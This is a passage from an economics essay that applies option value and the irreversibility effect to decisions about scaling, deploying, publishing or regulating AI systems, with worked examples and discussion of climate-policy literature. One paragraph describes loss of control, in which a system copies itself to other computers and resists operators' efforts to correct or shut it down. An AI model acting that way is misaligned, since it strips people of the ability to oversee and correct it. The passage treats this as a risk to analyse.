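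A large training run is not harmless in this sense, because somebody could steal the resulting parameters. Internal use and release fit the example even less well. If preparation carried an expected loss of more than 35, the developer should not prepare even for perfect news.

Chips are harder to classify. They do no damage while unused, but few companies would buy them and not use them. Whether an early order counts as preparation also depends on whether the company could order later. Suppose late preparation is possible but costs more than 5. A developer that waits for perfect news would pay for it only if the news were good, which happens four times in ten. Preparing early is then better only if late preparation costs more than 5/0.4 = 12.5. At a price of 10, waiting is worth 0.4 × 90 = 36, while preparing now is worth 35.

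Two of Epstein's models show how much this matters. In one, a firm can order equipment early at a low price or later at a higher one, and it adjusts its workforce once all uncertainty is resolved. Better information between the two orders makes the early order smaller. In the other, the firm can order equipment only at the start, and it hires labour after the signal but before it knows the price of its product. Better information then reduces the equipment order if labour can easily replace equipment, but increases it if the two work best together, because good news would be of little use without the equipment.

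Whether better information raises or lowers the equipment order depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a firm can swap one input for the other. For a common family of production functions, the order falls if the elasticity is above 1/(1 − μ) and rises if it is below. Here μ, which is less than 1, describes returns to scale, so doubling both inputs multiplies output by 2 to the power μ. When μ is 0.5, the threshold is 2. For an AI company, the comparable question is whether more researchers or better algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips.

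### When early choices change later payoffs

In the 1974 results, today's decision restricts what the planner can do later but does not otherwise change the benefits of later choices. *Option Value and Flexibility* calls these preferences additively separable, meaning that total benefit is the sum of one term for today's decision and another for tomorrow's. Many real decisions lack this property. For instance, pollution today increases the damage from later pollution, even if people remain free to cut emissions.

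Economists first faced these consequences in climate policy, where some had argued from the irreversibility effect that governments should cut emissions more today if they expect to learn how harmful warming will be. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem can't settle the question. They then derived their own sufficient condition and added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model. They found that, for most parameter values, governments should cut emissions less today if they expect better information.

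A government that will learn more about warming can cut emissions deeply later if warming proves severe and avoid needless cuts if it proves mild. Being unable to remove greenhouse gases from the air restricts it only if it would later want emissions below zero, which Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, consider rather unlikely. The comparison with AI depends on whether cutting back later can make up for scaling early. A company can reduce its own use of a system that turns out to be unreliable, but cutting back cannot make up for parameters that others have already copied.

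Gollier and colleagues studied a product that people enjoy now but that may prove toxic, with damage proportional to the total amount they have consumed. Expecting better research in the future has two opposing effects on how much people consume today. Research will let them match later consumption to the facts, so they expect to be better off, which encourages them to consume more now. But their later exposure will also depend more on what the research finds, and this added uncertainty leads a cautious person to consume less now.

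The balance depends on two measures of people's attitudes to risk. Let v be the satisfaction from a given level of consumption, with first three derivatives v′, v″ and v‴. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures dislike of risk. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how much more a person saves when the future becomes riskier. For small risks, and for risks with only two possible outcomes, better information always reduces early consumption if P is at least 2A, and increases it or leaves it unchanged if P is at most 2A.

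Many economic models assume constant relative risk aversion, meaning a person dislikes a gamble over a given percentage of consumption equally at every level of wealth. If γ is the strength of this dislike, A = γ/c and P = (1 + γ)/c at consumption c, so P exceeds 2A only when γ is below 1. Gollier and colleagues note that estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100. For more general risks, they found that no rule holds for every possible signal unless v belongs to a particular family of functions, which includes those with constant relative risk aversion.

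Their simulations compared a signal that reveals nothing with one that moves the chances of high and low toxicity from 50–50 to 70–30 in one direction or the other. With γ = 0.5, the more informative signal reduced early consumption from 10 to 4, or to below 2 if the toxic product could not be removed later. With γ = 2, early consumption rose as the signal improved when removal was possible. When it was not, consumption fell over part of the range of signal quality and rose over another part, because the two effects opposed each other.

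When early choices add to later harm, attitude to risk can determine whether learning justifies more or less caution, which it cannot do in the all-or-nothing model. This matters little for an AI system whose worst failure would cost its users a little money. It could matter a great deal for a technology that might change living standards everywhere, because the importance of an extra unit of benefit or harm would then differ greatly between good and bad outcomes.

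### Staying flexible instead of committing less

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that economists have been too quick to report failures of the effect. They define the effect as staying closer to the most flexible first-period choice instead of committing less. Under their definition, it holds when the best first-period choice with more learning is at least as close to the most flexible one as the best choice with less learning.

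They apply this definition to Epstein's firm, which buys equipment now and hires labour later, and measure flexibility by the range of output it can still produce. A small stock of equipment gives the widest range when labour can easily replace equipment, and a large stock does when it cannot. In both cases the firm's order moves towards the more flexible level, so what Epstein had counted as a failure of the effect becomes an instance of it. The preparation example also fits this definition, because only a prepared developer has both options in period two.

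The new definition covers more cases but gives less guidance. A developer told to stay flexible, rather than simply to commit less, must first find out whether spending more or spending less would keep its options open. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* states that the effect holds under this definition if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. Extra options do not always make information more valuable, as the case of the safe narrower system showed.

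Narain and colleagues accept that the irreversibility effect can fail in two ways. One comes from Freixas and Laffont's *On the Irreversibility Effect* (1984), which keeps today's and tomorrow's benefits separate and shows that the effect holds if the total value of the first choice is strictly quasi-concave. For a single quantity such as scale, this means roughly that value does not rise again once it has started to fall. The paper's counterexample uses a benefit that goes up and down like a wave, so that over one stretch more flexibility makes information less valuable.

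Narain and colleagues changed the later part of that wave to a straight line. Value still had more than one peak, but the irreversibility effect returned, so a single peak is sufficient but not necessary for the effect. They add that most plausible benefit functions would have a single peak anyway. This may be less true of AI than of the investments they had in mind, because value could rise, fall and rise again if useful and dangerous abilities appear at different scales.

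The other failure occurs in Epstein's model of saving. A person consumes part of their wealth now, saves the rest, and later learns something about the return on further saving. Although consumption is irreversible, the prospect of better information increases saving only if relative risk aversion is below 1. Above 1, the person saves less because better information will make the remaining wealth go further, leaving less reason to worry about the future.

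In Epstein's model, a single parameter measures both risk aversion and reluctance to shift consumption over time. Narain and colleagues separated the two in simulations. The irreversibility effect failed only when people were reluctant to shift consumption, and it could then fail at either high or low risk aversion. They consider this a special case that is probably unimportant in practice. That judgement is open to doubt, because in the standard model any risk aversion above 1 implies such reluctance, and much of the range of estimates that Gollier and colleagues cite is above 1.

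Narain and colleagues also object that comparing prudence with risk aversion gives a sufficient condition but not a necessary one. The disagreement is partly about the condition's purpose. Gollier and colleagues wanted a rule that holds for every signal, and Epstein had shown that when J′ is neither concave nor convex, some signals raise the choice and others lower it. A developer waiting for one particular safety test does not need such a general rule, because it can calculate the best scale with and without that test.

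### What a developer has to know

*Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (De Lara 2018, first circulated in 2009) gives a more direct way to tell whether better information raises or lowers the first choice. Someone who expects better information maximises the same total as someone who does not, plus the value of that information after the first choice. Better information lowers the first choice if this value shrinks as the first choice grows, and raises it if the value grows. This argument does not require smooth payoffs or a single peak.

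| First step | Value of perfect news if the developer does not take the step | Value of perfect news if it does | Effect of expecting the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling now, in the training-run example | 50 | 0 | Favours holding back |
| Preparing, in the preparation example | 0 | 40 | Favours going ahead |

Epstein's condition is hard to check from a description of costs and benefits, so De Lara looked for conditions on the payoffs. He found general ones that explain many earlier models, but concluded that only a restricted class of preferences appears to produce the effect for every signal. A developer that expects to learn more therefore can't conclude from that alone that it should commit less. It also needs to know how the news would change its later decision after each possible first step, what a postponed step would cost later, and how much, if at all, early scale affects the benefit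 or harm of later scale.

The prospect of learning can affect two parts of the same project differently. Suppose that in the all-or-nothing training-run example, scaling in either period requires harmless preparation in period one at a cost of 5. A developer that expects no news should prepare and scale at once, which is worth 45. If it expects perfect news, it should prepare and wait, which is worth 85. Expecting news therefore delays the scaling but not the preparation. If the chance of danger rises from 10 to 20 percent, preparing and scaling at once without news is worth −15, so the developer should do neither. With news, preparing and waiting is worth 75. The prospect of learning now increases what the developer should spend in period one, although it still should not scale until the news arrives.

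## Which effects of scaling and of delay can be undone

The irreversibility effect favours the action that leaves more choices open, which is not always delay. The training-run example has so far assumed that a developer can undo none of the harm from scaling, and that a developer that waits loses only the 10 it would have earned in period one. Neither assumption holds for every AI system.

### When part of the harm is reversible

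Suppose that after bad news in period two, the developer can prevent or repair a share r of the harm. A dangerous system then costs 500(1 − r) instead of 500, and scaling now is worth

10 + 90 − 0.1 × 500(1 − r) = 50 + 50r.

Waiting for perfect news is still worth 90, so waiting is better only if r, the share of the harm the developer can reverse, is below 0.8. Scaling now is worth 75 if the developer can reverse half the harm, so it should wait, but 95 if it can reverse nine-tenths, so it should scale now.

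The share r measures how much of the expected harm can be reversed, not how many failures can be. Suppose nine in ten dangerous systems each do harm of 50, which the developer can fully repair, and the tenth does harm of 4,550, which nobody can repair. The average harm is still 500. The developer can reverse 90 percent of failures but only 9 percent of the expected harm, so scaling now is worth 54.5. A long record of fixing small failures is therefore weak evidence that r is high.

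Reversal may also have a cost. If the developer could remove all the harm at a cost c, scaling now would be worth 100 − 0.1c, and waiting would be better only if c were above 100.

Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, studied land that an owner can restore at a fixed cost per hectare. He found that the prospect of better information could then either raise or lower the amount the owner should develop today. The same is true when a developer can scale by degrees. Suppose removing early scale in period two costs 100 for a full-scale system and proportionally less for a smaller one. With perfect news, the developer pays this cost in the 10 percent of cases where the system is dangerous, so each unit of early scale adds an expected cost of 10. With the imperfect safety test, it pays whenever the test flags a system, which happens 17 percent of the time, and more than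 half of the flagged systems are safe. The best early share is then 25 percent with perfect news but about 9 percent with the test. When the developer could not remove early scale at all, the best early share was smaller with perfect news than with the test.

### What a developer could withdraw after scaling

Until anyone uses a newly trained system, its developer can delete the parameters without loss to anyone else. Deletion fails if somebody has already copied the file, and a developer that has not noticed the theft will not know that it failed. Even after a successful deletion, the staff still know which methods worked, and if the company has announced its results, its rivals know what a system of that size can do.

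Ending internal use is also the developer's decision. The developer loses the system's labour and may have to redo some of the work by hand. If the system has written code for the developer's software, engineers need a record of each change before they can remove it, and they have to find any faults the system introduced. This gets harder with time, because later work builds on earlier work. After a day, the developer may only need to restore a backup, but after a year the system may have helped to design its successor, which would remain in place if the first system were switched off.

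When outsiders use a system through an interface on the developer's servers, the developer can restrict what it does, go back to an older version or cut off access. A government with authority over the developer could order it to do so. Much of the resulting harm falls on customers, because products they built on the system stop working. Cutting off access prevents further harm from the system's use, but it doesn't recover what users have already obtained. A criminal keeps any instructions he has saved, and a rival may have collected enough of the system's answers to train an imitation.

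After publishing the parameters, the developer can take down its own copy, and governments can forbid websites in their territory to host others. But anyone who has the file can keep running it and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. People can still limit the damage, for instance by fixing software that the system is good at attacking, so r may be above zero even though nobody can recall the file. But people who had no say in the release pay for most of those fixes.

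Economic dependence grows without any single decision. Firms reorganise their work around a system, let staff go and stop teaching the skills it replaced. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) describes a similar problem in polluted lakes. After a town diverts its sewage, algae stay abundant for years because the nutrients are now in the algae and the sediment, and trout may never return if another species has taken their place. The paper treats irreversibility as the extreme case of slow recovery, in which recovery takes longer than the period the planner cares about. The same reasoning applies to AI, where recovery time matters relative to the warning people get. A hospital that needed two years to train staff to work without a system could do little with a month's notice, even though the change is reversible in principle.

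Loss of control means that a system keeps acting despite efforts by the people responsible for it to correct it or shut it down. In a mild case, the system runs in one data centre and the operators can cut the power. If it has copied itself to computers elsewhere, withdrawing it is as hard as recalling published model parameters, and the system may also resist. In the worst case, people die or permanently lose the ability to decide their own future. Then r is zero, and the loss extends to choices that have nothing to do with AI.

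A developer may therefore have good reason to offer a system through its own servers without publishing the parameters, since it can still publish them after a trial but cannot return to a trial once they are public. The value of r at each stage also depends on how soon bad news arrives. A fault may be easy to remove if engineers find it in the first week of internal use, but almost permanent if a customer finds it two years later.

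### What delay cannot give back

Delay has irreversible effects too. A patient who dies in the year before a new treatment appears cannot benefit from it. Patients in later years still benefit, so a one-year delay eliminates roughly one year of the treatment's benefits, not all of them.

Some losses from delay may last longer. Let D be the expected value of everything that waiting permanently gives up, apart from the 10 that the developer would have earned in period one. Waiting is then worth 90 − D, and it is better than scaling now only if

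50(1 − r) > 10 + D.

The left side is the expected harm from early scaling that nobody could reverse, which is the chance of danger times the irreversible part of the harm. The right side is the benefit that nobody could recover after waiting. If r is zero, waiting is better when D is below 40. If r is 0.5, D has to be below 15, and once r reaches 0.8, waiting is no better than scaling now even if D is zero. The condition assumes that the news is accurate and arrives on time.

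D could include the loss of a lead over rivals, if a company that waits can never regain it. It could also include the harm from rules that outlast their purpose. A company can end its own pause at any time, but a legislature may take years to repeal a law. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, considers it unlikely that governments could revise major environmental regulations often, because it is so difficult to agree on them. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, treats political inflexibility as a source of irreversibility alongside sunk costs, which are money that nobody can get back. AI companies that have paid to comply with a rule may defend it because it makes it harder for newcomers to enter the market. Legislators can reduce this part of D by making a restriction expire unless they vote to renew it.

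Suppose a company has already spent 100 on chips for its data centres. If it delays training a new system, it loses the income the chips would have earned from that system in the meantime, less whatever they earn from other work, such as running existing systems. If those amounts were 12 and 9, the delay would cost 3. The company may not be able to earn the 3 later, because chips lose value as better ones appear. The 100 is mostly not a cost of delay, because training sooner would not recover it. For data centres that have not been built, sunk costs are a reason to wait, as in Pindyck's example of a widget factory.

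### Emissions and the cost of cutting them

Climate economists have faced the same conflict. Greenhouse gases stay in the air long after emissions stop, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But a power company that installs cleaner equipment cannot get its money back if the damage from warming proves small. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, describes large investments in low-emission technology as irreversible.

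*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) analyses two opposing effects of expecting to learn more. A society may want to emit less today in case the damage is permanent, or to spend less on pollution control in case the equipment turns out to be a waste. Pindyck reports that in an earlier model of Kolstad's, faster learning called for lower initial emissions when the cost of the policy was fully recoverable. When part of the cost was sunk, faster learning could call for either higher or lower initial emissions.

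In an example from Pindyck (2001), *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, a government can either spend $2 billion now to end emissions of a pollutant or wait ten years and then decide. Each ton of accumulated pollution does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years this will change to either $10 or $30, with equal chances. The discount rate is 4 percent, and 2 percent of the pollutant disappears each year. A government that waits will spend the money only if the damage rises to $30.

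By waiting, the government replaces a certain cost of $2 billion today with an even chance of paying it in ten years, which saves $1.330 billion in present value. But it accepts $0.824 billion of damage from ten more years of emissions, and $0.419 billion of expected damage from later emissions, which it will not stop if the damage turns out to be low. These add up to $1.243 billion, less than the saving, so waiting is slightly better than acting now. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have recommended acting now, because that is worth $0.5 billion more than never acting.

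| Case | Saved by waiting ($ billion) | Lost by waiting ($ billion) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Only 1 percent of the pollutant disappears each year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| Government can recover 90 percent of the policy's cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |
| Future damage is $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30 | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |

The case for acting now is stronger when pollution is more persistent or when the government can recover most of the policy's cost. Neither irreversibility always outweighs the other, so the government has to compare what it couldn't recover after acting with what it couldn't recover after waiting, as the AI developer does when it compares 50(1 − r) with 10 + D.

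In the last row of the table, the worst outcome is worse, yet the case for waiting is stronger. Pindyck explains that only the low-damage outcome affects the value of waiting here. If damage is high, the government will want the policy whether it acts now or in ten years, but if damage is low and it has already acted, it will regret having spent the money. This reasoning assumes that a late policy can still prevent most of the damage, so it would not apply to an AI system that did its worst harm before anyone could respond.

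Some climate models suggest that sunk policy costs matter more than irreversible environmental damage. In the 1998 paper, where policy costs are entirely sunk, Pindyck calculates that a government certain about future damage should act once it reaches $16 a ton. If the damage fluctuates by about 20 percent a year, the threshold doubles to $32. Sims notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often have a larger effect than irreversible environmental damage, and *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) found no significant effect from the accumulation of greenhouse gases. These results do not apply directly to AI. Cutting emissions means replacing power stations and machinery, whereas postponing a training run requires little new equipment. The irreversible loss from slowing AI is therefore mainly the benefits people go without.

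### The option-value case against early AI laws

In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Rinehart (2025) uses option value to argue against passing AI laws too soon. He says a wider gap between technology and regulation, which worries many people, can be a reason to wait, because legislators who wait can still act once they see which problems arise. He adds that American officials already have tools in the meantime, including product recalls, consumer protection law and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI. He accepts that companies want clear rules, but he thinks hasty state laws could leave people worse off than no new laws.

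This applies the sunk-cost side of the climate problem to legislation. Its weakness is that legislators who wait can still pass a law later but may lose the chance to prevent harm in the meantime.

Suppose the developer in the training-run example scales at once unless a rule makes it wait for perfect news. Introducing the rule costs an unrecoverable 20 in either period, so regulating now is worth 90 − 20 = 70. If a rule introduced after bad news could still reverse half the harm, it would be worth 75 − 0.1 × 20 = 73 for legislators to hold back, and Rinehart's advice would be right. If a late rule could reverse only a fifth, holding back would be worth 60 − 2 = 58, and legislators should regulate now.

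Rinehart's argument for waiting to legislate is stronger for a system that sorts job applications than for published model parameters, because a regulator could order the system off the market but could not recall the parameters. He also holds that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival. But detection helps only if people can still act on what they find, and after a severe loss of control they might not be able to. His argument is weaker, too, against a duty to report serious incidents, which restricts few later choices and would give legislators some of the information he wants them to wait for.

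### Would the same reasoning have delayed the industrial revolution?

Some critics of a pause in AI object that every large change is hard to reverse, so the argument for a pause would also have held back the industrial revolution. That is a good objection to a rule of delaying all large changes, but waiting has quasi-option value only if it may also bring useful news. People in 1780 could have kept their choice open by building their factories ten years later, but they had little prospect of learning in that time about distant effects such as a warming climate, or of acting together on what they learned. By the numbers in the training-run example, where waiting without news is worth 40 and scaling now is worth 50, they would have been right to go ahead. The same is true of AI developers if ten years of waiting would teach them equally little.

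The objection is weaker when it relies on how well industrialisation turned out, because a good outcome doesn't show that the decision was right. In the training-run example, a developer that scales at once gets a safe system nine times out of ten, but waiting is still the better choice given what the developer knows beforehand.

Every action is irreversible in the sense that nobody can relive the past. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, offers a more useful test. A loss is irreparable if people can do nothing to restore the earlier state, or cannot do enough. For such losses, he describes a precautionary principle under which people pay a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while they learn. In the training-run example, the premium is the 10 that the developer gives up by waiting.

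People can also care about irreversible losses for reasons unrelated to flexibility. They may feel that no other benefit could make up for the extinction of a species, even if they never expect to learn more about the species. The training-run example leaves out such judgements because it measures every gain and loss in the same units. A bank can refund a customer defrauded by an AI system, but nobody can compensate a person killed by one. Anyone who gives deaths special weight for this reason has to do the same for patients who die because a treatment came too late.

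## Learning by waiting and learning by scaling

In the training-run example so far, the developer learns by period two whether its system is safe, whatever it does in period one. That assumption suits a wild plant better than an AI system that nobody has built yet. If the developer could learn this only by scaling the system, waiting would be worth 40, as in the case without news, and scaling now would still be worth 50.

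### How much a delay has to reveal

Suppose that waiting one period exposes a dangerous system with probability q, and that a developer that finds no danger goes ahead. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × (1 − q) × 500 = 40 + 50q,

which is more than 50 only if q is above 0.2. A delay with a one-in-ten chance of exposing the danger is worth 45, so the developer should scale now. A delay with an even chance is worth 65, so it should wait. The formula is the same if q is the chance of learning the whole truth, good or bad, because a developer that learned nothing would scale anyway.

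The less likely danger is at the start, the more likely a delay must be to reveal it for waiting to be worthwhile. Suppose the initial chance of danger, p, is below one in six, so a developer without news would scale. If q is the chance that a delay exposes a danger that exists, waiting costs 10 and avoids an expected loss of 500pq, so q has to exceed 0.02/p. If p is 5 percent, q has to be above 0.4. If p is 2 percent, even a delay certain to expose the danger would only break even.

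Finding no bad news is also evidence. Suppose q is 0.5 and the developer can keep waiting, at a cost of 10 each period. After one period without bad news, its estimate of the danger falls from 10 percent to about 5.3 percent. A second period of waiting is still worthwhile, because it avoids an expected loss of about 13. After another quiet period the estimate is 2.7 percent, and a third delay would avoid an expected loss of only 7, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the developer should scale. Learning by waiting can therefore justify a delay without justifying an indefinite one. However, if nobody runs tests during a pause, q may be close to zero, and a quiet year then provides almost no information about the system.

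### The objection that development teaches

Economists raised the problem ten years after the original papers on quasi-option value. Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, and Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, independently considered cases in which people learn by developing. For example, an oil company may have to drill in a wilderness to find out how much oil is there. Waiting would not provide that information, so the usual argument for waiting fails.

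Freeman also claimed, contrary to the standard result, that quasi-option value could be negative even when information arrives by itself. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, traced this claim to a confusion. Freeman had calculated the net benefit of preservation, which is the value of waiting when news will arrive minus the value of developing at once, and called it quasi-option value. In Freeman's model, developing land brings a known benefit now and either a gain or a loss later, as scaling does in the training-run example. In that example, the net benefit of waiting is 40, but it falls to −10 if scaling early earns 60, while quasi-option value stays at 50.

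Fisher and Hanemann agreed with their critics, however, about learning through development. If people can learn about an irreversible project only by starting it, they wrote, it takes no algebra to see that this strengthens the case for some development. They also agreed with Freeman that an analyst can't estimate quasi-option value separately and then use it to make a decision, because the value is a result of a properly structured analysis of that decision.

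They disputed how often development is the only way to learn. Drilling shows whether an offshore field holds enough oil to be worth extracting, which is a fact about the benefits of development. But in most cases where economists had applied quasi-option value, the main uncertainty was about environmental costs or the benefits of preservation, which scientists can study without development. A proposal to build on a site may prompt the research, but the information still comes from the research. Fisher and Hanemann stressed that such research takes money and planning, and is worth doing only if it costs less than the information is worth.

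Graham-Tomasi adds that people often learn more when they conserve more, which strengthens the usual case for waiting. Something similar could happen with AI. If every school adopted the same AI tutor in the same year, researchers would have no schools without it for comparison, so they would find it harder to tell how the tutor had affected pupils' learning.

Even when development is the only way to learn, the case for a small project may not extend to a large one. Freeman assumed that developing nothing yields no information and that any development, however small, yields all of it. Fisher and Hanemann replied that the policy implications depend on how quickly the returns to further development diminish. Suppose the developer in the training-run example can learn the truth by scaling one-tenth of the way, and that this step carries a tenth of the later harm. With an immediate benefit of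 10√s at scale s, as in the earlier example of partial scaling, the small step is worth about 3 + 90 − 5 = 88, compared with 50 for scaling fully now and 40 for waiting without news. The step would lose this advantage if the developer learned nothing from it.

### When time reveals the danger

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied learning by waiting to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They asked how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but may prove dangerous, and concluded that adoption should be gradual and should usually accelerate over time.

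Their 2023 working paper describes an economy with many sectors, each of which uses either an old technology or a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have harmful uses in many sectors, which they call a "disaster". Their examples include disinformation that damages democracy, mass unemployment and cyberattacks that disrupt production. After a disaster, each sector that uses the new technology suffers damage proportional to the technology's capability. In the main version of the model, this damage is at least as large as the technology's output, so a planner acting for society would return every sector to the old technology if possible.

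Each sector has a given probability of being locked in, unable to return to the old technology, if it is using the new one when the disaster strikes. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest secondary education as an example, because schools might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed pupils' learning.

The planner does not know whether a disaster lies ahead. Let μ be the estimated probability that one does, and let λ be the rate at which it would then arrive, so that the average wait would be 1/λ years. As long as nothing happens, the planner becomes more confident, and μ changes at the rate

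dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

Before a disaster, the planner compares this year's gain from the new technology with the expected loss from being locked in. Let Q_N and Q_O be the output of a sector using the new and the old technology, g_N and g_O their growth rates, and ρ the discount rate, which is higher than both. Damage is δ times Q_N, and η is the chance of being locked in. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it when

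Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output this year. On the right, μλη is the chance per year that the disaster strikes and the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is what a locked-in sector would lose over all later years, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output. Dividing by ρ − g gives the present value of a yearly amount that grows at rate g.

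Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in δ, the damage the technology could do. Sectors with low δ adopt first, while the planner holds the others back so that a disaster cannot lock them in. The damage the planner will accept is roughly proportional to 1/μ, so it about doubles when μ falls from 8 percent to 4 percent. Adoption therefore speeds up even though the planner's estimate μ falls more and more slowly. The online appendix shows that if sectors differ instead in how useful the technology is, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time.

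In their numerical example, both technologies start out equally productive. The old one grows at 2 percent a year and the new one at either 2.6 or 3.8 percent, and the discount rate is 4 percent. The planner initially puts the probability of a disaster at 20 percent. The disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average and would lock in half of the sectors using the new technology. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. With these figures, their formula gives the following path as long as no disaster occurs.

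| Year | Estimated chance that a disaster lies ahead | Sectors adopting, 2.6% growth | Sectors adopting, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology spreads slightly sooner at first, because it pulls ahead of the old one more quickly, but then it spreads much more slowly. One reason for the slowdown is that its potential damage grows as fast as its output. At 2.6 percent growth, the present value of a lasting loss is about 71 times its first-year amount, and at 3.8 percent it is 500 times. The other reason is that a short delay loses only a small part of the total benefits when most of them lie far in the future.

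The result therefore depends heavily on damage that keeps growing with the technology. The multiple of 500 also rests on the assumption that a locked-in sector suffers this growing damage forever and that nobody finds a way to repair it. In the appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman also consider damage that stays fixed as the technology improves. Faster growth then calls for faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. Faster growth also calls for faster adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the benefit. They argue that many of the dangers people fear from AI do grow with capability, which is plausible for disinformation and cyberattacks but less obvious for harms with a natural limit, such as the exposure of a fixed set of private records.

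Their assumption about learning is harder to defend. In the model, the disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, so the planner learns just as much when nobody uses it. With 2.6 percent growth, no sector adopts the technology for about 18 years, yet the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20 percent to 9 percent over that time. In practice, 18 years without a disaster would be weak evidence about a technology that nobody was using. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made the assumption mostly for simplicity, though they consider it reasonable because people can often recognise misuses before a technology has spread everywhere. They also accept that early adoption might speed up learning or add to the risk, and that trying the technology in a few sectors might be worthwhile.

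### When use reveals the danger

The economist Joshua Gans (2025) argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that if regulators learn about harms from real use, they should generally allow faster adoption so that problems come to light sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes the opposite kind of learning, which Gans calls "lab learning".

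In a 2024 draft of the paper, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Adoption brings a benefit b per unit in each period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The planner doesn't observe the damage directly, but if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals the fraction of the economy that adopts it in the first. Adopting AI across half the economy therefore gives a one-in-two chance of discovering the harm, if there is one, while not adopting it gives no chance.

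In this example, the benefit is 1, the damage is 5, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. A planner that expects to learn nothing should adopt AI everywhere if the chance of harm is below 20 percent, and nowhere if it is above. The table shows how learning changes the best level of adoption in the first period. In the columns for lab learning, researchers have an 80 percent chance of discovering the harm if it exists, whatever the level of adoption.

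| Chance of harm | No learning | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 44% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

These figures come from maximising the payoffs in Gans's model directly, because some of the solutions in the draft contain algebraic errors. The figures match his general conclusions.

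If adoption is reversible and the planner learns from use, it should adopt AI everywhere even when the chance of harm is 30 percent. The planner expects to lose 0.5 in the first period, but it will then know whether AI is harmful. In the 70 percent of cases where it is not, the planner can keep using it. The chance to do so is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which exceeds the loss. If a lab could supply the same information, the planner would have no reason to accept the loss.

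Irreversibility weakens this argument because the planner cannot withdraw AI once it has adopted it. An optimistic planner that sees a 15 percent chance of harm then adopts less than it would if it expected to learn nothing. A mildly pessimistic planner that sees a 22 percent chance adopts AI in part of the economy to learn from it, although it would otherwise adopt none. At 30 percent, the planner adopts none because the expected harm outweighs the value of the information.

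The size of the harm matters as much as reversibility. In the reversible case, full adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 1.9/(d + 0.9). This limit is about 32 percent when the damage, d, is 5 times the benefit, and below 2 percent when it is 100 times the benefit. Learning from use is therefore a poor way to investigate a harm that would be ruinous within a single period, even if people could switch the technology off afterwards.

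Gans considers more familiar harms, such as misinformation, cybersecurity threats and job losses from automation, which he compares to the harms people feared from information technology and the internet. He associates catastrophic harm mainly with artificial general intelligence, a future system with broad human-level abilities, rather than with the AI of the time, which he describes as a set of prediction tools. He leaves out the possibility that AI will concentrate economic and political power, because he doubts that either lab studies or wider use would teach regulators much about it.

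For the harms he does consider, he gives good reasons to distrust laboratory evidence. Laboratory results carry over when the process works the same way outside, as it often does for medicines and building materials, but less well when people change their behaviour in response. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and have wider effects once millions of people use it. In schools, AI may make assessment harder and discourage pupils at first, but later give them new ways to learn. A short study could find only the early harm, and so delay a useful technology.

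Gans also considers policies that reduce the damage from AI, such as retraining workers, countering misinformation and strengthening computer security. These policies make early adoption less harmful, but they also make the information it provides less valuable, because there is less harm left to avoid. So when adoption is reversible and regulators learn from use, a planner who invests more in limiting damage has less reason to speed up adoption in order to learn.

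### Where the two models differ

Acemoglu and Lensman recommend delay and Gans generally favours speed, but they mostly agree once they make the same assumption about learning. When Gans adds lab learning and irreversible adoption to his model, he too finds that an optimistic planner should delay. If learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model came only from use, the planner's estimate of the chance of disaster would stay at 20 percent until some sector adopted the technology, which would remove much of the benefit of waiting.

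The training-run example can include both kinds of learning. Let q again be the chance that waiting exposes a dangerous system, and let z be the chance that scaling exposes it in time for the developer to respond. If the developer responds, it can prevent or repair a share r of the harm. Scaling now is then worth 50 + 50rz, and waiting is worth 40 + 50q. Waiting is better only if

q > 0.2 + rz.

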